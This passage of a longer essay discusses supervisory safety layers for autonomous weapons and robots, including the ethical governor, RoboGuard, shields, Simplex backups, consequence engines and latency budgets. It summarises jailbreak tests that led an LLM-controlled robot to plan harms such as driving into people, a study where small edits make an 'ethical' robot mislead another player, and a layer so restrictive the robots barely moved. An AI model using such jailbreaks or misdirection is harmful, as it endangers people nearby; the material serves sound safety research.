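An armed force could avoid some of the difficulty by restricting where it uses the robot. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, agrees that confining autonomous weapons to narrow domains may make discrimination much easier. Arkin has suggested missions such as guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. There, people have already decided that anyone who enters is probably hostile. The robot needs less skill as a result, but a lost villager or a defector could die because of that decision.

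Sparrow also objects to Arkin's standard that robots need only do better than soldiers. He argues that it relies on consequentialism, the contested moral view that actions should be judged by their results. A consequentialist has a strong reason to prefer a weapon that kills fewer civilians. But someone who thinks an attacker owes each person a proper effort to establish whether they are a legitimate target could agree that the robot kills fewer civilians and still reject it.

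### Checkers built on language models

Newer supervisory layers use a large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text to interpret and produce language, or a vision-language model, which can also interpret images. Some use the model to evaluate the robot's proposed action. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which uses a language model to turn general rules into detailed constraints and an ordinary algorithm to check the plan against them.

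The robot in the experiments was a small, unarmed wheeled vehicle. Its controller, also a language model, turned a user's request into a plan made of commands such as "goto" and "inspect". RoboGuard checks such a plan as follows.

1. Before the robot starts work, a designer supplies safety rules in ordinary English, such as "do not harm others", and a description of the robot's commands.
2. While the robot is working, RoboGuard receives its current map, a list of places and objects with the connections between them.
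3. A language model separate from the controller applies each rule to the map, reasoning in writing, and produces constraints in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about the order of events.
4. An algorithm joins the constraints with "and", converts the result into a state machine and runs the plan through it one command at a time.
5. If the machine finishes in an accepting state, the robot may carry out the plan. Otherwise RoboGuard rejects it.

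In one published example, the map showed a person at a place labelled ground_21. From the rule against harming anyone, the language model wrote the constraint

G(!goto(ground_21)),

where G means "always" and the exclamation mark means "not". The robot must never go to ground_21. The controller's plan began with that command, so RoboGuard rejected it.

The language model that writes the constraints never receives the user's request, so a user who tricks the controller into planning something harmful can't use the same message on the checker. This separation protects RoboGuard much as a separate governor protects against the controller's mistakes.

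#### What the experiments found

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard mainly with *jailbreaks*, prompts written to make the controller plan something it would normally refuse. They wrote 70 requests covering seven harmful behaviours, including driving into a person and blocking an emergency exit, and tried each in three types of simulated environment. With the most effective jailbreak they had prepared in advance, the robot carried out harmful plans in 92.3% of attempts without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The robot still completed all the safe tasks they tested when RoboGuard was on.

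They also ran 35 harmful requests on the real vehicle, with a camera and a laser scanner supplying the map. The jailbreaks succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it. They attribute the better result than in simulation to the harder situations they could create there. Even so, the real-vehicle test covered more of the problem than the cemetery scenario did, because the robot had to find and label the objects itself.

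In simulated offices, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the language model wrote out its reasoning and 12.8% of the time when it didn't. When Ravichandran and colleagues increased the randomness of the model's output, the success rate without reasoning rose to 25.7%, but with reasoning it stayed at 4.3%.

RoboGuard provably never passes a plan that breaks the constraints its language model has written. The proof does not cover the writing of the constraints, where the failures in the experiments occurred. Those failures involved rules with complicated timing or rules that required subtle judgements, such as recognising that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one test, a user asked the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard wrote no constraints and let the robot explore. It wrote a constraint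 to prevent the collision only after the robot had found someone. That was reasonable for a slow, unarmed vehicle, but if a person were missing from an armed robot's map, RoboGuard might not veto an attack on them.

### Fixed rules or generated ones?

Both checkers can report the constraint that a rejected plan broke. Dennis and Fisher count this ability to justify decisions as a strength of the ethical governor. If it vetoes a strike, an investigator can trace the decision from the constraint back to the assertions that made it true. RoboGuard adds a sentence explaining why it wrote each constraint, but the sentence doesn't always match. In the example with the person at ground_21, it also wrote a constraint for a doorway:

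G(goto(doorway_1) → F(!goto(doorway_1))).

According to the explanation, the robot must leave the doorway immediately, but F means "eventually", so the formula doesn't require it to leave at once. An operator who read only the explanation would think the rule was stricter than it is. The governor's legal text and logical form can also differ, but a lawyer can find that error before the mission. RoboGuard writes its constraints while the robot is working, when there may be no time for a lawyer to read them.

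RoboGuard is better at applying a general rule to things its designers never listed. Arkin's team had to decide in advance that a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. A language model could infer this from the rule "do not damage cultural property" and a map with a cemetery on it. RoboGuard's model inferred from a map that a robot shouldn't block a doorway, which partly answers Sharkey's point about common sense. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every such constraint by hand for general-purpose robots, and suggest that the checkers may have to be "safety generalists" too.

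The two systems also fail differently in unforeseen situations. The governor often vetoes an attack on an unfamiliar target because no obligation covers it. RoboGuard passes any plan that its constraints don't forbid, so if its language model doesn't produce a constraint covering a danger, nothing else in the checker will stop the robot. A weapon with a RoboGuard-style checker would therefore still need a separate rule that forbids firing by default.

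The governor is also more consistent than RoboGuard, because it reaches the same verdict whenever it has the same evidence and constraints. RoboGuard's verdict depends on the constraints its language model writes for that map. In the published examples, RoboGuard forbade the robot to inspect a hammer, but it also missed constraints because of subtleties such as a hammer's possible use as a weapon. Changing the model could change the constraints even if the English rules stayed the same, so the developers would have to test the checker again. The governor's verdicts can still be wrong, but its consistency makes errors easier to reproduce and fix.

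A designer could combine the two by letting a language model add prohibitions to a fixed list that lawyers have approved, but not remove any. Since an attack has to pass every prohibition, a mistaken addition could cause a false veto but couldn't release a weapon that the fixed list would have blocked. By contrast, only one obligation has to be true for the governor to let an attack proceed, so a language model that wrote its own obligations could authorise an attack that no commander had ordered. People should therefore write the obligations.

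## Choosing what the robot does instead

After a veto, the robot still has to do something, called the *substitute action*. In the cemetery scenario, the aircraft resumed its mission. In Arkin's notation, this is the null response, which rules out only lethal action. An aircraft that did nothing at all would crash, so somebody has to design the rest of the robot's behaviour.

Suppose the supervisory layer vetoes a missile shot at an enemy truck because the truck is outside a school. The robot has five broad options.

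| Substitute | In the example | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing lethal | The aircraft flies on | It needs no search and no new judgement | The truck may go on to attack somebody |
| Alter the action | The aircraft uses a smaller weapon or another aiming point | It keeps the military purpose of the attack | The altered attack can still kill bystanders |
| Hand over to a backup controller | A simple autopilot without access to the weapons takes over | Engineers can verify a simple controller thoroughly | It can do little except keep the aircraft safe |
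| Replan | The planning software waits until the truck has left the school | It can find options that the layer doesn't contain | It may find a version of the attack that slips past the rules |
| Ask a human | An operator decides | The operator may know that the school is empty | It needs a working radio link and enough time |

Replanning works best when the planner knows why the layer refused, so the ethical governor sends it the constraint that the attack would have broken. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) describe a similar arrangement for systems that talk to people. An observer checks each proposed response and can filter it, have the model generate another or redirect the conversation. They used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. With a weapon, repeated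 checks raise the chance that one will miss a violation, so a designer could limit how many attacks the controller may propose against one target.

Asking a human doesn't remove the need for a substitute either, since the robot has to do something while it waits for the answer.

### Shields for learned controllers

Programmers can't easily edit a learned controller to remove a bad choice, so researchers often put a *shield* around it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two kinds of shield for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A "preemptive" shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. A "post-posed" shield lets the controller choose freely, then replaces the action if it is unsafe. Only the post-posed shield is post facto suppression, and engineers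 can add it to a controller that is already trained.

To build either kind, engineers write the safety rules in temporal logic and supply a rough model of how the environment can respond to each action. An algorithm treats the two as a game in which the environment may make any move the model allows. It then computes W, the set of states from which the robot can stay safe indefinitely, whatever the environment does. If g is the current state of the game, l the latest observation and δ the function that gives the next state, a post-posed shield handles the chosen action a as follows:

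- if δ(g, l, a) is in W, the robot carries out a;
- otherwise, the robot carries out a different action a′ for which δ(g, l, a′) is in W.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank that must not overflow. The valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and has to stay open for at least 3 seconds once the controller opens it. Opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank, so the shield keeps it closed at any level above 93.

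The governor checks whether a proposed attack breaks a rule. The shield is stricter because it also checks whether a safe action will still be available afterwards. An aircraft that can't turn sharply needs this second check to stay out of a forbidden area, because once it reaches the boundary it can't avoid crossing.

The proof behind the shield holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. If a hypothetical model capped pedestrian speed at 2 metres a second, the proof wouldn't cover a child running faster than that.

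Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields intervene only when necessary, but the substitute action need not resemble the original. In the basic design, a′ can be any safe action, chosen arbitrarily in advance. To stay closer to the controller's objective, they suggest that the controller rank several actions so the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one. On an armed robot, the next action in the ranking might be another attack, so the rules would have to be just as reliable for that attack.

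Correcting a controller from outside has drawbacks. If the shield repairs every unsafe choice during training, the controller may never learn to avoid those choices, so the shield has to stay on afterwards. Adding the shield only after training can be worse for performance. According to *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), the controller may by then have learned an unsafe strategy that conflicts with the shield, which makes each intervention more disruptive. A faulty shield can also reject good actions, as *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) points out. That paper's design includes a default policy for states in which the shield finds no safe action; on a weapon, the obvious default would be to hold fire.

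### A trusted backup

The *Simplex architecture* temporarily replaces the whole controller rather than a single action. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used it to try out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running. It also suits learned controllers because it doesn't require them to be proved safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it partly because realistic learned systems still can't be completely verified.

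The backup has to work differently from the main controller, because a second copy of the same learned software would probably make the same mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also describes this weakness of ordinary redundancy.

The monitor also has to switch while the backup can still bring the robot back to safety. Engineers therefore calculate the backup's *region of attraction*, the set of states from which it can do so. If they can certify only a small region, the monitor must take over before the robot leaves it, which gives the main controller little freedom. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for mobile robots by giving the monitor several backups and calculating their safe regions while the robot is running. The robot stayed safe in tests with deliberately introduced faults.

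For an armed aircraft, a Simplex backup could fly home with the weapons locked. It couldn't decide whom to attack, because that would require a simple, verified controller for distinction and proportionality, and nobody has one. Simplex is therefore most useful after a veto when the robot's movement is itself dangerous.

### The convoy, the hospital and the taxi

The ethical governor can alter an attack as well as block it. In the convoy scenario, the convoy has a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a stationary taxi to its south. The attack passes the tests for identification, prohibitions and obligations, so the governor searches for a way to carry it out that keeps harm to bystanders within a limit.

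Arkin's team gave each weapon hypothetical figures for use against a small convoy. The aircraft in this scenario carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs.

| Weapon | Chance of neutralising the convoy | Radius of combatant casualties | Radius of noncombatant casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 feet | 20 feet |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 feet | 2,000 feet |

The search runs like this:

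1. Select the most effective weapon for the target.
2. Find the release positions from which it would neutralise the target, and discard any that would break a prohibition, such as by damaging the hospital.
3. Estimate the "carnage" from each remaining position, counting damaged buildings and casualties, and keep the position with the least.
4. If that amount is acceptable for a target of this military necessity, approve the attack.
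5. If it isn't, or if no position is left, try the next most effective weapon. If there are no more weapons, block the attack.

The bomb's large radius means it can land some distance from the convoy and still neutralise it, so the search has more positions to choose from. Moving the impact away from the hospital and the apartment building tends to bring it closer to the taxi. The governor found a position for the GBU-12 that damaged neither building but might kill the people in the taxi, and it permitted the strike.

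Step 4 depends on a table that sets how much collateral damage the governor tolerates at each grade of military necessity.

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
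| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Arkin's team graded targets in the mission area at 2, so the possible deaths in the taxi had to count as "low" collateral damage. The table doesn't give the number of deaths at which low becomes medium. The team described the values as purely hypothetical, so it would be unfair to read them as a proposal for real missions.

But any working version would need a table or formula like this one. Whoever sets the grades and defines "low" makes the moral judgement about whether the taxi's occupants may die, while the search only does geometry and arithmetic. If an officer regraded the convoy from 2 to 1, the same search would reject the bomb, because no release position completely removes the danger to bystanders. At grade 5, the table permits even high collateral damage, so only the prohibitions could still block the strike.

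The search also starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first acceptable result, so it approved the bomb without testing a Hellfire missile, whose casualty radius is a hundredth as large. This fits poorly with Walzer's principle of double intention, because a missile might have spared the taxi. The missile is less effective, though. If each had an independent 20% chance of neutralising the convoy, even four would have only about a 59% chance. A commander who compared the two weapons might still choose the bomb, but the algorithm never compares them. A better version would test every weapon before approving any.

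### Simulating each alternative

The governor searches among ways for the robot to attack one target. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a layer that compares different kinds of action, including ones that help somebody. Their *consequence engine* runs alongside the robot's controller and simulates each possible next action to predict what will happen to the robot and to others nearby. It then scores the danger to each.

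In one example, a robot and a human are both heading for a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the human, which keeps the human from reaching the hole. A layer that vetoed collisions would have blocked the only action that helps.

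Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. One robot had the engine, and the others stood in for humans who couldn't see a virtual hole 60 centimetres across. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible actions ten seconds into the future. The engine ran on a laptop, and a tracking system supplied each robot's position, so the experiments tested the choice of action much more than perception.

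When one stand-in headed for the hole, the robot deflected it in every run. When the team sent two towards the hole at about the same time, the robot rescued one in 16 of the 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14, according to Winfield's (2014) *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper.

The robot usually had time to save one of the two stand-ins. But the engine recalculated every half second with no memory of its earlier choice, so the robot could start towards one stand-in, switch to the other and reach neither. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) gives the same explanation. Many of the successes happened by chance, because small differences in starting time or position put one stand-in at risk before the other.

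The team could have added a tie-breaking rule but left it out because they thought it needed an ethical basis, not just an engineering one. That is a reasonable position on whom to save, but a less convincing reason to let the robot keep switching, since almost any ethical view would prefer one rescue to none. A reader of the blog post quoted an Asimov novel in which a robot facing equal harms picks one at random and sticks to it.

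Other supervisory layers have the same weakness. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how a shield that steps in only at the last moment can make a system oscillate at the edge of its safe region. A designer could require the robot to keep its substitute action unless another becomes better by a set margin. The margin shouldn't be too large, though, because frequent recalculation also corrected errors in the e-puck's predictions as it got closer to the other robots.

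As with the governor's table, the moral judgement in a consequence engine is in the scoring. Vanderelst and Winfield showed this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) with two humanoid robots playing a game in which one of two buttons brought a reward. The robot with the ethical layer scored each action by its predicted outcome for the other player, and pointed out the right button when that player was heading for the wrong one. Changing one line so that the robot scored its own outcome instead made it take the reward for itself. Reversing the sign of the other player's score made it direct that player to the wrong button. The prediction software was the same in all three versions.

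### The robot that barely moved

The Bristol team counted rescues. If they had counted only the collisions their robot caused, a robot that stood still would have had a perfect record. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) made this kind of mistake with their supervisory layer and reported it as a negative result in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*.

Their layer checked the movements of simulated robot arms on six tasks, such as stacking blocks. They ran 50 attempts per task with the layer on and 50 with it off, and inserted unsafe movements. On the five single-arm tasks, the layer cut violations by 98.2% to 100%. On the two-arm task, it cut them by only 34.9%, partly because it monitored just one of the arms.

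With the layer on, the robots completed none of the tasks. The designers had placed a keep-out zone in the middle of the space where the arms had to work. Whenever an arm came within 8 centimetres of the zone, the layer replaced the entire command with zeros. It did so on 75% to 100% of steps, depending on the task, so violations fell largely because the robots barely moved.

The zero success rate is weak evidence by itself. Four of the tasks used untrained controllers, and without the layer only the two-armed task had any successes, in one attempt out of 50. The share of discarded commands is much better evidence because it shows directly what the layer was doing. An earlier test missed the problem because it recorded violations, blocked actions and delays but not whether the robot finished the task.

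The same problem exists for weapons. If a broken sensor put every target next to a cemetery, the governor would veto every attack and its record would show no violations. Anyone who reports fewer violations should also report how many permissible actions the layer let through and what the robot did after each veto. Qin and colleagues suggest checking beforehand that the layer allows a movement already known to be good. For an armed robot, the equivalent would be an attack that lawyers have agreed is permissible.

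### When doing nothing also harms

Suppose an enemy truck bomb is driving past a cemetery towards a crowded market. The rule protecting cultural property stops a robot aircraft from firing, so the aircraft flies on and the bomb kills people in the market. Every available action would have broken a rule or harmed somebody, so the robot needed a way to choose the lesser wrong.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) rebuilt the consequence engine in a form that allows formal proofs and gave it a general rule for such choices. A designer ranks the types of individual the robot might affect, for example humans above robots, and gives each bad outcome a severity score. For each action, the engine adds up the scores for the highest-ranked type, then keeps only the actions with the lowest total. It chooses among those by the total for the next type, and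 so on.

The ranking is strict, so no benefit to robots can make up for even a slightly worse outcome for humans. If a military designer ranked civilians above friendly soldiers, the smallest extra risk to a civilian would outweigh any number of soldiers' lives. A weighted sum would allow trade-offs between the two, but somebody would have to set the weights.

Adding up the scores within each type can also lead to bad choices. With the scores from the hole example, three people in low-speed collisions total 12, while one person falling into the hole scores 10. The engine would therefore let one person fall to spare three others from low-speed collisions. A designer who noticed this could avoid it by making the score for a fatal outcome much larger.

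Sometimes no action helps. In one case that Dennis and colleagues simulated, the hole was between the robot and the human, and the robot couldn't get past it in time. A fair evaluation shouldn't count such a case as a bad choice by the layer.

Less dramatic cases can be just as hard to settle. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) describes a simulated care robot that reminds an elderly resident to take medicine. The resident acknowledges the reminder but doesn't take it. The robot can tell a care worker, which overrides the resident's choice, or just log the missed dose, which may harm the resident's health. It can also remind the resident again, but if it only ever does that, the result is the same as logging. One of the robot's rules requires a report, but it may break a rule if the alternative fits the priorities its designers have set,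 such as autonomy over wellbeing, and matches the recorded opinions of a care expert.

That flexibility is useful when the choice is between a report and another reminder, but it would be dangerous if it let an armed robot set aside prohibitions on killing. A safer design would keep those prohibitions fixed and apply the lesser-wrong rule only to non-lethal substitutes, such as warning people in the market or alerting troops who could block the road. In the truck-bomb case, this might not be enough to save the people in the market. But a robot that could override the prohibitions would be allowed to fire whenever its simulator predicted that waiting would be worse, and such predictions can be crude. The e-puck's engine, for example, modelled everyone as continuing in a straight line at the same speed.

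## Stopping the action in time, before and after release

A supervisory layer's decision to stop a lethal action can be correct but come too late. Sensors have to detect the danger, software or a person has to assess it, the stop command has to reach the weapon, and the weapon has to respond, all while the action can still be stopped.

### The latency budget

Let t<sub>0</sub> be the moment a danger appears and t<sub>N</sub> the point of no return. The layer can stop the action only if

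t<sub>sense</sub> + t<sub>check</sub> + t<sub>comm</sub> + t<sub>act</sub> ≤ t<sub>N</sub> − t<sub>0</sub>.

The left side is the total delay, or *latency*, and the right side is the time available.

In an invented example, a guided bomb is 12 seconds from impact when a civilian walks into the target area. The bomb can steer away until 5 seconds before impact, which leaves 7 seconds to divert it. Its designers could rely on an operator watching the bomb's video from a distant base to do this, or on software inside the bomb.

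| Step | Remote operator | On-board software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing the civilian | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Checking whether the attack is still permissible | 8.0 s | 0.3 s |
| Communication | 3.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Actuation | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| Total | 13.0 s | 2.3 s |

The software finishes with 4.7 seconds to spare, while the operator's command would take effect a second after the bomb hit. A faster radio wouldn't be enough, because the operator's path would take 9.9 seconds even if signals arrived instantly. With the current delays, the operator would have 2 seconds to notice the civilian, judge the attack and send the command, and people often judge badly when that rushed.

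The on-board software can't save anyone who appears less than 7.3 seconds before impact (its latency plus the last 5 seconds), and the remote operator can't save anyone who appears less than 18 seconds before. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers about 11 metres in 7.3 seconds and 27 metres in 18. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 100 and 250 metres in the same times. Before release, the layer should therefore account for people and vehicles that could reach the target area in that time, as well as those already inside it.

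The time budget has to hold for the slowest latency that engineers consider credible, not just the average. If the software usually takes 2.3 seconds but occasionally takes 8 because its processor is busy, it misses the deadline on those occasions.

For a moving robot, latency turns into distance. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that has to stop before it reaches an obstacle. If v is its speed, τ its latency and a its braking deceleration, the distance it needs is

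d<sub>stop</sub> = vτ + v²/(2a) + d<sub>margin</sub>.

The robot is moving at 1.2 metres a second and needs 0.95 metres of clear space to stop safely, given a latency of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres. Something blocks part of its view, so it can rely on only 0.8 metres, and the layer should refuse the movement. Braking and the margin use 0.65 metres, so a layer with a latency below 0.125 seconds could safely have let the robot move.

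*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to this kind of supervision, calls states in which a crash can no longer be avoided "inevitable collision" states. If we ignore latency and safety margins, a vehicle heading toward a wall at distance d enters such a state when its speed exceeds √(2ad), where a is its maximum braking deceleration.

A veto before release is easier to time, because the layer can hold the fire command until the check finishes. A slow check then delays the shot but doesn't let an unchecked one through. The delay can leave friendly troops exposed, and the scene has more time to change before the shot.

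### A check that takes less than a microsecond

A computer can test a simple rule in almost no time. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a supervisory layer on a simulated mobile robot with one arm. The layer first checks whether the robot may use a skill such as grasping, then whether the request obeys rules about force, speed and forbidden zones. Over 5,000 runs, the two checks together took 0.47 microseconds on average, and in 99% of runs they finished within 0.72 microseconds.

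The timer covered only the rule evaluation, in a Python program on a desktop computer, and left out sensing, movement and the messages between a robot's components. Qin and colleagues estimate that each exchange of messages on a real robot typically takes 100 to 500 microseconds, or roughly 200 to 1,000 times as long as the check. Even that is short compared with a robot arm's usual control cycle of 1 to 10 milliseconds. The layer was also given each skill's permissions and risk level in advance. In the bomb example, cutting the check from 0.3 seconds to a microsecond would still leave about 2 seconds of latency, most of it from detecting the civilian. The measurement is good evidence that simple rules needn't slow a robot down, but it doesn't cover checkers that query a large model, which are far slower.

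#### Watching an action that is under way

The layer also monitors actions after approving them, in case the robot starts to press too hard or a person comes close. Qin and colleagues report that it detected 61.3% of violations during execution. The robot carried on unsafely after 22.2% of violations, down from 100%.

The detection figure is weak evidence about real monitoring, because the simulation used a random draw to determine whether the layer detected each violation. The chance of detection, called the sensitivity, was 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 depending on the environment. These average 0.6, so a result near 60% mainly reflects the values the team chose. For a weapon, the most important violation to detect would be a person coming too close. The layer detected such violations only 24.8% of the time, because it reacted to them only in environments with a sensitivity above 0.7.

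To address the concern about circularity, Qin and colleagues varied the monitor's sensitivity from 0 to 1. Detection rose from 0% to 96.4%, and unsafe continuation fell from 79.6% to 0%. At a sensitivity of 0.5, detection was 39.6% and unsafe continuation was 40.0%. They present this as a choice between missed violations and false alarms, because a more sensitive monitor should raise more alarms when nothing is wrong. That is plausible, but they report no false-alarm rate, so their figures show no disadvantage to maximum sensitivity.

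Detection also has to come early enough. If each reading independently has a chance s of revealing the danger, the chance that at least one of k readings does so is 1 − (1 − s)<sup>k</sup>. Suppose the monitor on the bomb takes one reading a second with s = 0.25. Over the 12 seconds before impact, it has about a 97% chance of detecting the civilian. But only the first six readings leave enough time to divert the bomb, and together they have about an 82% chance of detecting the civilian. A test that counted every detection before impact would overstate how many civilians the monitor could save. Qin and colleagues list detection latency among their measures but report no result for it.

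### When an approval goes stale

A check uses evidence from a particular moment. If the scene changes before the weapon takes effect, the approval may no longer be valid, even though the layer assessed that evidence correctly.

Programmers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied it in databases managed by language models in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. For example, a model may decide to delete a file because nothing refers to it, but another program adds a reference before the deletion happens. Zheng and colleagues introduced harmful or harmless changes during the gap and tested each safeguard on 3,520 decisions.

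| Safeguard | How it works | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that caused a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | Makes the change at once | 45.5% | 0% |
| Early check | Checks the record, then makes the change | 45.5% | 0% |
| Version check | Refuses if the record has changed at all since the model read it | 0% | 80% |
| Condition check | Tests the safety conditions again as part of making the change | 0% | 0% |

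The early check did no better than no check. The experimenters made a harmful change in 45.5% of trials, and the early check missed every change.

The early check did much better when the other programs made their changes at random moments. In one busy setting, 66.0% of unchecked writes were unsafe, but with the early check the rate never exceeded 0.2% in any setting. The check typically finished in under a millisecond, so a change rarely fell into the gap between the check and the write. A rifle that fires immediately after a check leaves a similarly short gap, but a bomb that falls for 30 seconds gives people far more time to walk into the target area.

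A battlefield version check would cancel an attack whenever anything in the scene changed, so it would veto almost every attack in a busy street. Retesting the rules is more useful, and the ethical governor does this whenever its controller proposes a shot. But in the database, the condition check missed all five hazards that its conditions didn't cover, while the version check caught three of them because those three changed the record. A weapon's designer could combine the two by retesting the rules just before release and treating any large, unexplained change as a reason to look again.

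Some of the language models misreported which version they had read, so a version check that relied on their numbers allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions, compared with none when the system kept its own record. For the same reason, a supervisory layer should record for itself when the robot gathered its evidence, instead of accepting a time supplied by the controller.

The study also supports the governor's practice of telling the planner why it refused an attack. When Zheng and colleagues told models only that the record had changed, the models retried the unsafe write after 48.2% of blocks. Naming the failed condition and giving its current value cut that figure to 1.6%. A robot that keeps proposing the same forbidden attack wastes time it could use to find a better course.

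The comparison has a limit, though. A database can lock a record so that nobody else changes it until the write is complete, but an armed force can't usually lock a street. The layer has to allow for changes it hasn't observed. One way, which Or describes, is to approve action a only if it satisfies every constraint in every state the world might now be in:

c<sub>k</sub>(a, s) ≤ 0 for every constraint k and every state s in U,

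where U contains all the states consistent with the evidence. Suppose the robot last saw a pedestrian 3 seconds ago and people can run at 5 metres a second. The pedestrian could now be anywhere within 15 metres, so the attack has to be permissible for every position in that circle. The circle keeps growing until the robot looks again, so old evidence leads to a veto even if no rule mentions its age.

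Some learned controllers make staleness worse. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the safety of models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. Some of these models plan a series of movements from one observation to make the motion smoother. If a suppression layer approved the whole series at the start, that observation would be most out of date by the last movement. Checking each movement separately fixes this but adds latency, and Li and colleagues warn that such delays can make a correct decision ineffective.

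### A last-moment takeover in service

Since 2014, some of the US Air Force's F-16 fighters have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of the aircraft seconds before it would hit the ground. In these cases, the pilot has often blacked out in a hard turn or lost track of which way is up.

The system repeatedly predicts where the aircraft would go if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g. It compares this escape path with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path reaches a safety buffer above the terrain, the system takes over and flies the manoeuvre. It returns control once the aircraft will clear the ground.

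This approach could work for a guided bomb too. The layer would keep checking whether the bomb could still reach an empty field. If the field were about to go out of reach and the attack's permissibility were still in doubt, the layer would divert the bomb there. A designer would then have to treat continuing past the point of no return as a decision that needs justification.

#### Do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions

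According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, the developers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements as "do no harm", then "do not interfere", then preventing collisions, even though preventing collisions is the system's purpose. Under "do no harm", the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling or when a component it depends on has failed, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery. Under "do not interfere", it stays inactive during landings and the pilot can turn it off. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying, which gives them less protection.

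The order reflects how pilots react to false alarms. During development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and lose all its protection. Engineers call an unnecessary or badly timed intervention a *nuisance*. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports a consensus that a good intervention should be "timely and aggressive".

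To define "timely" as a number, the developers ran a study in 1995 in which pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds. Each pilot started to recover when the dive became uncomfortable, then rated the timing and their own anxiety. The researchers measured how much time was left at that point before it would be too late to clear the ground. From the results, they set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS starts its recovery with less time than that left, an alert pilot would already have acted, so the takeover doesn't count as a nuisance.

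#### The record, and how far it transfers

Auto GCAS has a good record. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither page is dated, so the totals may differ only because one is older. Both organisations helped develop the system, but a saved aircraft is fairly easy to verify. The totals don't include nuisance interventions or crashes that the system failed to prevent.

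This is strong evidence that software can take over at the last moment without making an aircraft unusable, but much weaker evidence that a weapon could do the same to protect people. AFRL explains that Auto GCAS relies on satellite positioning and a database of fixed terrain. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) adds that the system uses no machine learning. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes how researchers have extended such systems to other aircraft and to fixed obstacles such as no-fly zones, but none of these uses requires software to decide whether somebody is a civilian.

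Auto GCAS also handles faults in a way that would be dangerous in a weapon's veto. If a component fails, the system does nothing and leaves the pilot in charge. An armed robot may have no pilot, so its veto layer should block the shot when its sensors are unreliable.

A weapon's designer also should not copy the order of priorities without asking who benefits. An F-16 pilot has to put up with unnecessary pull-ups but is also the one at risk of hitting the ground, so it is reasonable to consult pilots about the balance. With a weapon, the two kinds of error harm different people, so soldiers could accept an order of priorities that is bad for the people near the target.

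### After the weapon has left

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective or has special protection, or that the attack can be expected to violate the rule of proportionality. The article makes no exception for weapons already in flight.

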